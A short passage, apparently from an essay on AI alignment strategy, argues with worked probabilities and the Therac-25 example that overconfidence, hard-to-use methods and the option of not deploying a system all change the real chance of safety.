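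The product would overestimate the chance of safety if trusting a method makes people careless. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured several patients. Kroll and colleagues partly blame overconfidence in the machine's design for the neglect of early incidents. A mathematical proof could inspire even more confidence. Better methods may also be harder to use. If a method with *p* = 0.95 is so demanding that companies apply it properly only 30% of the time, the chance of safety is 0.285. A weaker method with *p* = 0.7 that they apply properly 60% of the time gives 0.42.

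The table also leaves out the choice not to run a system. In the bottom row, the method fails in 80% of cases. If companies recognised half of those failures in time and kept the system switched off, they would avoid harm in another 40% of cases, and the total would rise from 0.12 to 0.52 with no improvement in the method. This may be the most valuable thing a good organisation can do while alignment remains unsolved. But one company's restraint gives little protection if a rival runs a similar system, so effective restraint would require the kind of international agreement that Ammann now considers less likely.
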